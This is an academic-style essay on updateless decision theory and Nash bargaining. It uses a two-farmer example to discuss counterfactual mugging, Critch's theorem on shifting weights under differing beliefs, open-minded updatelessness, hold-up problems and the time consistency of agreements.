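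The early agreement has a practical advantage if the parties can't observe each other's fallbacks. Under late bargaining, Ben would benefit from pretending that his land had done well. Under the early agreement, the split is 50–50 whoever was lucky, so he gains nothing by lying.

However, bargaining early can leave one party worse off than waiting. Let utility equal grain again, and suppose that pooling produces 40 extra units in a dry year. In a wet year, a flood destroys all the grain, and they can only bargain over whether Ana may use a track across Ben's land. Using it is worth 20 to her and doesn't affect him. If they wait for the weather, they gain 20 each in a dry year and Ana gets the track in a wet year, so her expected gain is 20 and Ben's is 10. If they bargain beforehand, the Nash solution gives Ana only 10 of the 40 extra units in a dry year, because she would get the track in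 a wet one, and each has an expected gain of 15. Both results are efficient, but Ana would rather wait. The prospect of mutual benefit is therefore a good reason to adopt the updateless rule in the first example, but Ana needs another reason to adopt it in the second.

### Counterfactual mugging

A lucky party who could leave for 60 units faces a milder form of a well-known puzzle. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a being called Omega, who is always honest and can predict what people will do. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, so it is asking you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay $100 on tails.

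Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of zero. You hear about the game only after the coin has landed. You will never meet Omega again, and paying has no further effect on anything. Nesov also supposes that the coin lands the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, so you can't console yourself that another version of you is collecting the money in one of them.

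Ana's position after a wet spring is similar. She gives up 10 units by staying, and in return Ben would have given her 50 units if the spring had been dry.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory later in 2009. He looked at the choice from the point of view of a program deciding what to output for a given input. The same program, or an equivalent one, may also run elsewhere, such as inside Omega's prediction. If the output for "tails" is "pay", you lose $100 on tails, and Omega also predicts on heads that you would have paid. The program evaluates both consequences with the probabilities it had before it received the input, so it pays.

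*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives formulas for two versions of the theory. In the first, the agent chooses, separately for each observation o, the action a that maximises E[u | I do a after observing o]. The agent calculates this expected value using its prior, even though it has observed o. In the second version, which Dai introduced in 2010, the agent chooses the whole policy π that maximises E[u | my policy is π].

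Dai made the change because an agent following the first version can fail to coordinate its own choices. In an example from Demski and colleagues, you press a red or a green button, forget your choice, and then choose again, knowing that this is the second time. You get $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing for one of each. Under the first version, if your prior makes it likely that you pressed red the first time, you press red again. Under the second version, you compare complete policies and press green both times.

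Like Dai's theory, the updateless bargaining rule compares complete policies. But Dai's agent has one utility function, so the theory doesn't determine how Ana and Ben should divide their gains. The bargaining rule determines the division by maximising the Nash product, and the parties can then treat the resulting policy much as Dai's agent treats its own.

### Why a lucky party might keep to the policy

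The argument that Ana should accept 50 units after a wet spring, when she could leave for 60, has five premises:

1. Before the spring, sharing equally in both kinds of weather is worth 7.07 to Ana, and farming separately is worth only 3.87.
2. Ben would share after a dry spring only if he expected Ana to share after a wet one.
3. Ben can tell what Ana would really do, so she can't benefit from his sharing while planning to keep her own harvest.
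4. Ana had already taken the possibility of a wet spring into account when she judged the policy, so the rain gives her no reason to think she judged it badly.
5. A rational party does what the best policy prescribes, even after finding out which circumstances it is in.

The second and third premises are about Ben and may be false. A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more ordinary version of the mugging, in which your neighbour Bob buys you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery while you are out. The ticket costs $100 and loses, and he asks for his money back. Several people who replied thought you should pay. Others pointed out that you have a continuing friendship with Bob, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you were the sort of person who wouldn't have repaid him. If Ben would share his grain after a dry spring regardless of what he thought of Ana, her best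 policy is to take it in dry years and keep her own in wet ones.

The fifth premise is the one philosophers dispute. When Ana decides, the rain has already fallen, so the dry spring in which Ben would have helped her is no longer possible, and 60 units are better than 50. She can agree that the policy was excellent and still ask why she should act on it now. In the discussion of Nesov's post, one commenter answers that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you have to pay when asked. Another replies that Omega has already tossed the coin, and that paying $100 now can't increase anyone's chance of getting $10,000.

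*On Functional Decision Theory* makes the second commenter's point about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's theory, which is closely related to Dai's. In one of their cases, you can see $1,000 in one box and may also see $1 million in another. A predictor has usually filled the second box only for people who will leave the $1,000, so those people generally end up rich. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that leaving the $1,000 is rational, because we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. The critic replies that taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than leaving the $1,000, and that the predictor is rewarding irrational people.

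Counterfactual mugging is a harder case for Yudkowsky and Soares's side than Newcomb's problem, where people who leave the $1,000 behind at least end up with a million. Someone who pays Omega after tails is poorer than someone who refuses, and the only money they can cite in their defense is what they would have received after heads. In one variant, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays out $10,000 if you would also have paid after the opposite result. A person who always pays gets $9,900, and a person who never pays gets nothing, so caring about what would have happened can make someone richer in every circumstance. This doesn't completely answer the objection, because after either result you would still be $100 better off if you refused and Omega had predicted that you would pay after the other one.

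One can also defend keeping the policy without claiming that it maximises anything. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the intuitions behind theories like Dai's come from a separate consideration, something like cooperating with your past self. On this view, Ana's 50 units are worth less to her than 60, and she accepts them the way people keep promises that have become inconvenient. I find this more plausible than the claim that leaving would be a mistake in reasoning, at least when Ana has made an actual agreement with Ben. But it is a weaker basis for the rule, because a party who doesn't care about her past self's plans hasn't made any mistake.

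Fairness can also depend on when we judge it. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) notes that a coin flip between two unequal outcomes is symmetrical only until the coin lands, and that some writers value this symmetry enough to give up the usual conditions for rational choice under risk. The 50–50 split of the harvest avoids this problem because it is equal whatever the weather.

### Enforcement and disposition

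Parties who can sign an enforceable contract don't need to settle any of this. Nesov points out that if you knew about Omega's game in advance, you could arrange to lose $1,000 to a third party if you failed to pay the $100. You would then pay after tails simply because $100 is less than $1,000. Ana and Ben could each deposit grain with a miller before the spring, and whoever broke the agreement would lose their deposit. If, for simplicity, we subtract a lost deposit from the party's final amount of grain, a deposit of a little over 10 units is enough to stop the lucky party from leaving. About 36 units is enough even if the lucky party expects to get 85.9 by reopening the negotiations.

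The updateless rule for evaluating a bargain is therefore separate from the question of whether the parties themselves are updateless. Two updateful farmers can measure their gains under the prior, sign a contract, and rely on the miller afterwards, but they have to sign before the spring. Forethought's report *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses agreements that are possible only before or early in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress in AI, because they depend on nobody yet knowing how things will turn out. Like Ana and Ben's contract, these agreements don't require the parties to disagree about the odds.

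A disposition to comply can replace the miller, but only if Ben can recognise it. Omega can recognise it by assumption, and the computer programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues study can do so by reading each other's code. Ben has to judge Ana's character from her past behaviour, and he may be wrong. If he wrongly thinks she would leave, he will refuse to share after a dry spring, and she will get nothing in return for the 10 units that her disposition makes her give up in wet years.

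If the parties have neither a miller nor a reliable disposition, they could still agree in advance that the lucky one gets 60 units and the unlucky one 40. Neither then gains by leaving, and each has an expected utility of 7.04, only slightly less than the 7.07 from equal sharing. The lucky party must still refrain from demanding 85.9 units, but this is a smaller concession than giving up grain they could have had alone.

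The case most like Nesov's is the one where Ana and Ben first meet after the rain, and Ben asks for half the harvest because that is what they would have agreed to before the spring. By the updateless formula, he is right. But if neither knew that the other existed, Ben's behaviour after a dry spring could hardly have depended on an accurate prediction of Ana's, so the second and third premises probably fail. Ana then has little reason to accept less than she would get by bargaining after the rain, unless she and Ben reason so similarly that each one's choice is good evidence of the other's.

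### Whether an updateless agent would stay updateless

An updateful Ana who expects to be tempted has a reason to change herself or pay for a contract that binds her, but an updateless Ana seems to have none, since she already does whatever she would have wanted to commit to. Demski and colleagues try to prove this. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance, and a property of an agent "tiles" if earlier versions of the agent trust later versions to keep it.

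Their first theorem covers the version of Dai's theory that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it produces, not on how the agent thinks. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

The proof assumes very little about how the agent ranks policies. It also works for the product of Ana's and Ben's gains, as long as this too depends only on behaviour, so a pair who chose their joint policy by the updateless rule would have no reason to prefer a policy of replacing the rule later. However, Demski and colleagues find their theorem unsatisfying, because an agent that settles every future choice in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet predict, and no realistic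 agent could do the calculation.

The paper therefore proves a similar result for the version that chooses one action at a time, but under much stronger assumptions. Each act of self-modification can change only one future response, and the agent must expect its separate choices to fit together. It must also have an accurate or optimistic estimate of how good its later choice will be without knowing what that choice is, which the paper compares to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The paper presents its results as mathematical sketches. They concern an agent's trust in itself, so Ben would still need other evidence that Ana was an agent of this kind.

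### How much depends on the prior

The updateless rule requires a prior, and the choice of prior can matter as much as the choice between the two rules. Suppose Ana and Ben see a weather forecast before they make their agreement. With a fallback of 60 for the lucky party and square-root utilities, the Nash solution depends on the forecast as follows:

| Chance that Ana will be the lucky one | Ana's share | Ben's share |
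|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 | 50 |
| 2/3 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 4/5 | 72.3 | 27.7 |
| Certain | 85.9 | 14.1 |

Each split applies whatever the weather. The last row is the updateful result, so the two rules are the two ends of a range. If Ana and Ben saw the forecast in March and made their agreement in April, Ana has a reason to start from April's probabilities and Ben has a reason to start from February's.

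Demski and colleagues study a version of counterfactual mugging that helps with this problem. Omega lets you watch some practice tosses of a coin of unknown bias, then tosses it again, asking for $10 after heads and paying $100 after tails. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those particular practice tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead considers what you would do after every series of practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay as if the coin were fair.

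An updateless agent can therefore learn from evidence and act on it. Whether it should depends on whether other parties respond to what it would have done if the evidence had been different. If Ben decides whether to cooperate by considering what Ana would do given the forecast they both saw, they should both use the forecast. If he will cooperate only with someone who would have offered equal shares after any forecast, Ana may do better to ignore it.

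The prior must also cover beings and situations that the agent never meets. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, a policy of paying has the higher expected value in advance only if $4,950 × (1 − p) is greater than $10,000 × p, so p must be below about 33 per cent. Most people would think No-mega far less likely than Omega once they had met Omega. An updateless agent has to use the chances it assigned before either one appeared, and it may have had no good basis for them.

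This difficulty is worse for an agent with limited time to think. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible", because the beliefs it starts with can be almost anything. If the agent keeps to the policy that looked best at the start, its later behaviour may be based on a guess.

### Possibilities that nobody had thought of

A party may also discover a possibility that was missing from its prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish two responses in *Open-minded updatelessness*. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and follows its original policy, if that policy prescribes anything for the new situation. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given the discovery, and adopts the policy that would have been best under that prior, as far as its past actions allow.

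The main example is a game of chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict what she will do. Alice loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she swerves while the other driver goes straight. If she is committed to going straight, a normal predictor will swerve and she loses nothing, but a crazy predictor will go straight regardless. If the chance of a crazy predictor is p, her expected loss from this commitment is 10p. If her policy is instead to swerve when the other driver goes straight, she always loses 1, because normal predictors will foresee this and go straight too. Alice should therefore be willing to swerve if p is greater than 1/10.

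Now suppose Alice commits to going straight before she has considered that a predictor might be crazy. She then sees the other driver coming straight at her, and the possibility occurs to her. If she is closed-minded, she keeps going, and if the predictor is crazy, they crash. If she is open-minded and thinks she should have set p above 1/10, she swerves.

Open-mindedness lets normal predictors exploit Alice. A predictor who knows that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers can go straight to make her think of them. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no way of choosing policies can both be optimal under the revised prior and rule out this kind of exploitation. They define one version of open-mindedness that is optimal and another that rules out the exploitation. They prefer the optimal version because the other can leave Alice following a policy that she now thinks was a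 bad choice from the start.

Ana and Ben could face this problem without any predictors. Suppose they have agreed on equal shares, having considered only wet and dry springs. Then there is a late frost, which neither had imagined. Ben would have harvested nothing alone, and Ana would have harvested 60 units. If they are closed-minded, they split the harvest 50–50. An updateful Ana would reopen the bargaining and expect 85.9 units. If they are open-minded, they ask how likely they should have considered a frost before the spring. If they decide that frost, rain and drought should have had equal chances, they give the frost a weight of only one third, even though it has happened. Ana would then have been the lucky one in two of the three cases, and she gets 62.5 units, as the second row of the table shows.

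The open-minded answer seems fairer than the other two, since Ben still benefits from the insurance they both wanted, and Ana gets credit for an advantage they would have recognised if they had thought about it. But she gains 12.5 units from the discovery, so she has a reason to look for neglected possibilities that favour her and to exaggerate how likely they were. Ben has the same incentive with possibilities that favour him.

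They also need a method for revising the prior, and Macé and colleagues don't specify one. Reverse Bayesianism, a proposal from the philosophical literature, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Wet and dry springs would then remain equally likely, but the rule doesn't determine the probability of a frost. Critics add that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. For example, a late frost might suggest that the climate is drier than anyone thought.

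Ana and Ben also lose something by waiting until they understand the situation better. The longer they study the weather before agreeing, the more they know about who will be lucky, and the less insurance they can offer each other. In a contest like chicken, waiting may also let the other side commit first. Macé and colleagues worry that advanced AI systems could respond to this pressure by committing themselves before thinking it through. Being updateless doesn't prevent this, because an agent has to use its initial prior to decide which of its later choices should depend on what it learns. This is why Ana's threat and Ben's refusal could end in a burnt crop even though both were updateless.

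## When the parties hold different beliefs

The question of whether to use February's forecast or April's assumed that on any given day Ana and Ben agree about the odds. If they don't, there are two priors, and each party has to judge both the policy and the lack of an agreement by its own. The rule becomes

maximise ∏_i (E_i[u_i | π] − E_i[u_i | no agreement]), with no gain negative,

where E_i is an expected value under party i's prior. Suppose Ana is 90 per cent sure of a wet spring and Ben is 90 per cent sure of a dry one, and that farming alone would give Ana 40 units after a wet spring and nothing after a dry one. She expects 36 units from farming alone, but by Ben's prior she should expect only 4. If the rule used his figure, it would count a share of 30 units as a large gain for her, although she would rather farm alone.

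For simplicity, suppose from now on that each would harvest 20 units alone in any weather. They have 100 units to share, and utility equals grain. An equal split gives each a gain of 30, so the product of the gains is 900. But they could also agree that whoever predicts the weather correctly takes everything. Each then expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 units, a gain of 70, and the product is 4,900. This agreement is the Nash solution, even though the two expected shares add up to 180 units and the harvest is only 100.

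The parties bet less if they dislike risk and their beliefs differ less. If each has square-root utility and is 60 per cent confident of winning, the winner gets about 69 units and the loser 31.

### Critch's theorem

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out the general pattern. He considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them, and asks which policies for the machine are Pareto-optimal when each player judges by their own beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi had recommended maximising a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Critch shows that when beliefs differ, the weights have to change as observations come in. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are initial weights w_A and w_B such that, after any series of observations o, it chooses the action that maximises

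w_A P_A(o) E_A[u_A | o] + w_B P_B(o) E_B[u_B | o].

Here P_A(o) is the probability of those observations under Ana's prior, given the machine's actions so far. Each party's weight is therefore its initial weight times the probability of the observations under its own prior, given those actions.

With only two possible observations, the proof is short. As before, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, here w_A E_A[u_A] + w_B E_B[u_B]. We can write out both expected values and collect the terms for each kind of weather:

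- Wet: w_A P_A(wet) u_A(wet) + w_B P_B(wet) u_B(wet)
- Dry: w_A P_A(dry) u_A(dry) + w_B P_B(dry) u_B(dry)

The policy can prescribe different actions for wet and dry springs, so maximising the wet-spring and dry-spring terms separately maximises the total. With equal initial weights, Ana's weight after a wet spring is nine times Ben's, and she takes all the grain. If the agreement covers several years and each party makes the same prediction every year, the yearly ratios multiply. Two wet springs make the ratio 81 to 1, and a dry one then brings it back to 9 to 1.

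Critch's proof uses the resemblance to Bayes' rule. He imagines a single decision-maker who is unsure which player's beliefs and utility function, taken as a pair, are correct. Evidence for one player's beliefs then also raises the weight on that player's utility function. This imagined decision-maker is only a device for the proof, and good forecasting doesn't make anyone's values more correct.

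A machine with fixed weights can't produce the same policies. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them and the whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure of green. Each expects 27 if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, compared with 20 if it cuts the cake in half. With fixed weights, the robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, halves it between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake above 2/3, whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break a tie, but one of them would still expect no more than 20.

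*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) restates the theorem and covers the case in which the parties share the same beliefs. Their priors then give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of the weights never changes and Harsanyi's fixed-weight sum is correct.

### How the Nash rule sets the initial weights

The theorem allows any initial weights, including zero for Ben. Under the Nash rule, a party's initial weight is 1 divided by its expected gain, as before, except that each party now calculates its gain by its own prior. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo derive the combined formula for a group of experts. After a signal s, expert i's weight is proportional to

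P_i(s) / (expert i's expected gain from the whole policy).

Suppose Ana is still 90 per cent sure of a wet spring but Ben thinks wet and dry are equally likely. The Nash solution gives Ana 91.1 units after a wet spring and nothing after a dry one. Her expected gain is 62 and Ben's is 34.4, so the ratio of her initial weight to his is 5 to 9. After a dry spring the ratio is 1 to 9, and Ben gets everything. After a wet spring the weights are equal, so every split has the same weighted sum. The weights alone would therefore allow a policy that gives Ana nothing in any weather, which is worse for her than farming alone.

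A policy can satisfy Critch's theorem and still leave a player worse off than they would be without an agreement, which Critch lists as a limitation of his result. Among tied policies, the Nash bargaining solution again selects the one with the largest product of gains.

### An experiment on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) prove the theorem again and test a simple agent built on it. The agent moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that a move fails with probability 0.2.

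When every move succeeded, the agent first headed towards goal 2. Each success raised the first principal's weight relative to the second's by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes the ratio had risen about sixfold, and at the ninth frame the agent turned towards goal 1. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. The first principal had given this no chance, so that principal's weight fell permanently to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

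Desai and colleagues also examined when the losing principal would be tempted to stop cooperating. At each step they ran 100 simulations under that principal's beliefs to estimate what it would still expect to get. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned and then fell sharply, while the first principal's collapsed after the single slip. These two runs illustrate the theorem and show that a party can remain content with the policy long after its weight has started to fall. They took place in a toy environment, so they don't show how real partners would react.

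### Betting everything on a mistake

The Nash rule's condition that no gain be negative applies only to expected gains, so it doesn't protect the loser of the grain bet, who gets nothing and would have had 20 units by farming alone. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Critch says he doesn't regard his result as a recommendation. He worries that people will accept such a policy because it looks excellent by their own beliefs, and that those whose beliefs are wrong will lose a little more control with every observation. He describes this as a trade-off between cooperation and fairness.

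Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, question whether such a policy is an improvement. When two people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken, which is not so when they trade because their tastes differ. They therefore propose that a change counts as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single set of beliefs could justify everyone's preference. The grain bet fails this test compared with an equal split, because no single probability of rain gives both Ana and Ben more than 50 units. The earlier agreement to insure each other against the weather passes, since even odds justify it for both.

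However, the bet passes if we compare it with farming alone. At any shared probability of rain between 20 and 80 per cent, both parties would expect more than 20 units. Anyone using the test to restrict the Nash rule must therefore compare agreements with each other as well as with the disagreement point. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, later argued that the test may be too narrow for people who face ambiguity and don't reason from a single set of probabilities.

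Critch studies these policies mainly because they make agreement more likely. A plan that isn't Pareto-optimal may needlessly leave someone worse off than their fallback, and the deal may then collapse. This is a strong argument when the alternative is a war or an arms race, which are the cases he has in mind. But a bet can also lead the parties into wasteful cooperation. Suppose Ana and Ben would each harvest 55 units alone, so that pooling would waste 10 units. Both would still rather pool and bet the whole harvest than farm separately without a bet, because each expects 90 units from the bet.

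The parties could also share their evidence before they bet. Critch's theorem assumes that each already knows the other's beliefs and sees no reason to change their own. If Ana knows that Ben has rainfall records she hasn't seen, she should treat his confidence as evidence, and she might give up some of her weight in return for seeing the records. But Ben expects 90 units only because Ana disagrees with him. If his records convinced her, the Nash rule would give them 50 each in expectation, so he has a reason to hide the records.

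Ben may also have a reason to lie about his beliefs. In the example where Ana is 90 per cent sure of rain and Ben thinks a wet or dry spring equally likely, he expects 54.4 units if he is honest. If he claims to be 80 per cent sure of rain, the rule gives him 38.9 units after a wet spring and still gives him everything after a dry one, so under his true beliefs he expects 69.4. Critch mentions misreported beliefs as an unsolved problem.

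A simpler protection is to limit the stakes. If Ana and Ben agree that neither can end up with less than the 20 units they would each get by farming alone, the winner gets 80 and the loser 20. Each still expects 74 units, and the product of gains is 2,916. By their own estimates, both give up some expected utility in exchange for this protection.

### When the observation helps them choose

The grain bet only moves grain from one party to the other. If what the parties observe also helps them make a better decision, an early agreement can benefit both, whichever of them is right. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo show this for experts who want the same outcome but disagree about how to achieve it.

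In a version of their example with numbers added, one of two new treatments is better than the current one by 1, and the other is worse than it by 2. Two experts disagree about which new treatment is the good one, and each is 90 per cent sure. They can run a trial that favours the good treatment with probability 3/4. If they bargain before the trial, they agree to adopt whichever treatment it favours, for an average gain over the current treatment of ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = ¼.

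If the experts bargain after the trial, the one whose favourite treatment lost still puts the odds at 3 to 1 that it is the good one, and refuses to adopt the other. They therefore keep the current treatment and gain nothing. It would take three such results in a row to change this expert's mind.

The early agreement is worth ¼ on average whichever treatment is the good one. An outsider would therefore prefer it to late bargaining whatever they believed about the treatments. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that, with two possible states of the world, late bargaining has this defect if the experts disagree, the data are informative, and the feasible set is strictly convex with a smooth boundary. For two experts and any number of states, they prove the weaker result that late bargaining is inefficient by the experts' own priors if the experts disagree enough about which data to expect.

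The weights are again the cause. If the experts bargain before seeing the data, an expert whose prior predicts the data well gets more weight as the data arrive. If they bargain afterwards, the weights depend only on how much each expert then expects to gain, so the most sceptical expert tends to get the most weight and the group reacts too little to the evidence.

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo conclude that speculation on different beliefs, which has a bad reputation in financial markets, may be essential to good collective decisions. Their argument is strongest when the parties share a goal, as their experts do. The expert who loses the debate over treatments still wants the patients to recover, whereas Ana gets nothing she wants if she loses the grain bet.

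### When the parties already know their own situation

The parties can make an early bargain only if they can negotiate before learning their circumstances. Suppose that when Ana meets Ben, she already knows whether her well is good or bad. Alone, she would harvest 40 units with a good well and nothing with a bad one. Ben would harvest 20 alone, and he thinks each kind of well is equally likely. Game theorists call the two possible versions of Ana "types". As after the spring, it is too late for Ana and Ben to make the bargain they would have made before she knew.

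Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended Nash's theory to cases like this. Their solution, as Treutlein presents it, treats each type as a separate bargainer and maximises

∏_t (x_t − d_t)^p(t),

where the product runs over the types of both parties. Here x_t is what type t expects once it knows its own type, d_t is its disagreement utility, and p(t) is its prior probability. Besides versions of Nash's axioms, the solution rests on two new ones. The first requires that splitting a type into two identical types, which share its probability, changes nothing. The second concerns problems that differ only in the probabilities of the types. If two such problems have the same solution, any mixture of their probabilities must have that solution too.

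If Ben can inspect the well, the solution gives Ana 70 units with a good well and 30 with a bad one, so each of her types gains 30, and so does Ben. The updateless rule depends only on her average, so any two shares that average 50 would satisfy it. She could get 20 units with a good well, half of what she could harvest alone.

If Ben can't inspect the well, Ana would claim that it was good even if it was bad. Harsanyi and Selten therefore consider only outcomes that can arise as equilibria of a bargaining game, or as mixtures of them. In this example, Ana's share must be the same whatever she says about her well, and the product over types is largest when she gets 55.6 units. The updateless rule with the same restriction would give her 50. She gets more under the product because it gives small gains a large weight, and with a good well she gains little over her 40 units.

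*Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) derives a different generalisation of the Nash solution to private information from three axioms. One concerns probabilities, one is a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and one covers what happens when a randomly chosen party dictates the outcome.

Treutlein applies the product over types to his distant agents, who know their own values but not those of the others. Differences in belief reduce these agents' gains from cooperation. An agent who thinks that most others share its values expects little help from those who don't, but it still has to give up resources to help them. With square-root returns to resources, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of the probability that each type assigns to meeting the other. With logarithmic returns, they fall more slowly. If every agent is certain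 that all the others share its values, there are no gains from trade.

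## Keeping or renegotiating the agreement as circumstances change

So far, Ana's and Ben's alternatives have stayed the same after they signed their agreement, but a long agreement tends to change them. Suppose that the pooled harvest of 100 units depends on Ana keeping her tools at Ben's farm, and that she couldn't get them back if she left the agreement. Leaving would then give her 10 units and Ben 50. If they had never agreed, she would have 20 and he would have 40. Only their situations have changed, not their utility functions.

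The never-agreed baseline is still (20, 40), so the Nash split from it still gives Ana 40 units and Ben 60. The leave-now baseline is now (10, 50), and the Nash split from it gives Ana ½ × (100 + 10 − 50) = 30 units and Ben 70. Under the leave-now baseline, Ana gets 10 fewer units because she did what the agreement required.

Some changes would have happened without any agreement. If a new road is built past Ben's land, for example, he would do better alone even if he had never met Ana. Under the updateless rule, the baseline already includes the chance of such luck. The tools are different because the agreement itself weakened Ana's position and strengthened Ben's.

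### The hold-up problem

A hold-up problem arises when one party makes a sacrifice that pays off only within the relationship, and the other can then use it to demand better terms. To see how this affects Ana, suppose she can also pool her land but keep her tools, which yields a harvest of only 90 units.

| Ana's choice | Harvest | Split from the never-agreed baseline | Split from the leave-now baseline |
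|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her tools | 90 | 35 to 55 | 35 to 55 |
| Hands them over | 100 | 40 to 60 | 30 to 70 |

Under the never-agreed baseline, Ana gains 5 units by handing over her tools. But under the leave-now baseline she loses 5, so she keeps them, and 10 units of grain never grow. Ben ends up with 55 units instead of the 60 he would have had if he could have promised not to reopen the split.

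Under the leave-now baseline, handing over the tools lowers Ana's fallback by 10 units and raises Ben's by 10, which together lower her share by 10. She gets half of whatever the tools add to the harvest, so she hands them over only if they add more than 20 units. Under the never-agreed baseline, she hands them over if they add anything.

The leave-now baseline also rewards useless precautions. If Ana has handed over her tools but owns a spare set, leaving would give her 20 units instead of 10, and her share would rise from 30 to 35. She would therefore give up as many as 5 units to own tools that she never expects to use.

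Ben can solve the problem by paying Ana in advance. When Ana hands over the tools, he gains 15 units and she loses 5, so any payment between 5 and 15 leaves both better off. If they bargain over this payment by the Nash rule, he pays her 10, and they finish with 40 and 60, as under the never-agreed baseline. But he must already have the 10 units, because he could renegotiate a promise to pay after the harvest once he had the tools.

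### Why a recomputed Nash solution moves

The same difficulty arises even when nobody sacrifices as visibly as Ana. In a differential game, the parties act continuously over time and their actions change a shared state, such as the number of fish in a lake. At the start, the Nash solution selects a path for the whole game. Partway along it, the number of fish has changed, and so have the catches the parties can still get with and without cooperation. If they apply the Nash rule again to the rest of the game, they will usually choose a different path from the original one. Rettieva, in *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems*, credits Haurie's *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution* (1976) with raising this problem.

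In the earlier example of two decisions, the first was worth 10 to Ana or 1 to Ben, and the second 1 to Ana or 10 to Ben. A single bargain let each win the one they cared about more. But once the first has been decided in Ana's favor, the Nash solution for the second alone is a coin toss. If they recompute at that point, Ana expects 10.5 in total and Ben only 5, instead of 10 each.

Ana and Ben had equal bargaining weights in the original bargain, but in the new one Ana's weight is ten times Ben's. Recomputing leaves out the 10 units of utility she has already received, so she is weighted as the party who is getting very little.

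Recomputing the solution does not change the agreement if the ratio between the parties' remaining gains over leaving is the same as at the start. This is the line property again, with the disagreement point moving over time instead of by mistake. The point can move directly away from the solution as well as towards it. If leaving becomes worth 10 units less to both Ana and Ben, the point moves to (10, 30) and the split is still 40 to 60. When Ana gives up her tools, however, her gain over leaving rises from 20 to 30 and Ben's falls from 20 to 10, so the solution moves in his favour.

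*On a class of linear-state differential games* (Hoof, 2020) identifies a class of games in which renegotiation always returns the original solution. The parties must choose constant strategies, such as a fixed amount of pollution each year forever, and the state must enter their payoffs linearly. The result makes sense because pollution inherited from the past harms each party by the same amount whether or not they cooperate. This harm cancels out of the gains from cooperation, so the bargaining problem is the same every year.

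Martinet, Gajardo and De Lara (2019), in *Bargaining with Intertemporal Maximin Payoffs*, find a different exception. Each stakeholder in their model cares only about the lowest level that some indicator ever reaches, such as the size of an endangered population or the employment rate. Their decision rule can achieve any efficient outcome and gives the stakeholders no reason to renegotiate, as long as the bargaining solution satisfies a strong form of individual rationality. Both exceptions depend on special payoffs, which Ana and Ben may not have.

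### Why fixed weights give a consistent plan

Parties who keep their original weights don't have this problem. Suppose a policy maximises the weighted sum of total utilities, Σ w_i U_i. After some years, each party's total consists of what it has already received, A_i, and what it will still receive, R_i, so

Σ_i w_i U_i = Σ_i w_i A_i + Σ_i w_i R_i.

Nothing the parties do now can change the A_i. If another way of continuing had a larger Σ w_i R_i, they could have written it into the original policy and raised the whole sum. But the original policy had the largest sum, so its continuation is still the best. The argument also holds when outcomes depend on chance, because the original policy could have prescribed the better continuation for the observations that occurred.

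In the two-decision example, the original weights are equal. The unweighted sum rises by 10 if Ben wins the second decision and by 1 if Ana wins it, so Ben wins, as planned.

The parties may recompute the Nash product, provided they include everything that went into it originally. After Ana has won the first decision, letting Ben win the second gives each of them a total of 10, for a product of 100. A coin toss gives 10.5 × 5 = 52.5, and letting Ana win again gives zero. The coin toss looks best only if they leave out the first decision, which makes its product 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the product of each alternative zero. If the agreement covers uncertain events, the totals must also include utilities from circumstances that didn't arise, because the original product used expected utilities.

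Chistyakov (2021) gives a counterexample from differential games to a well-known general claim that Pareto optimality is consistent over time. The argument above needs narrower conditions, namely that utilities add up over time, the weights stay the same, and a best policy exists.

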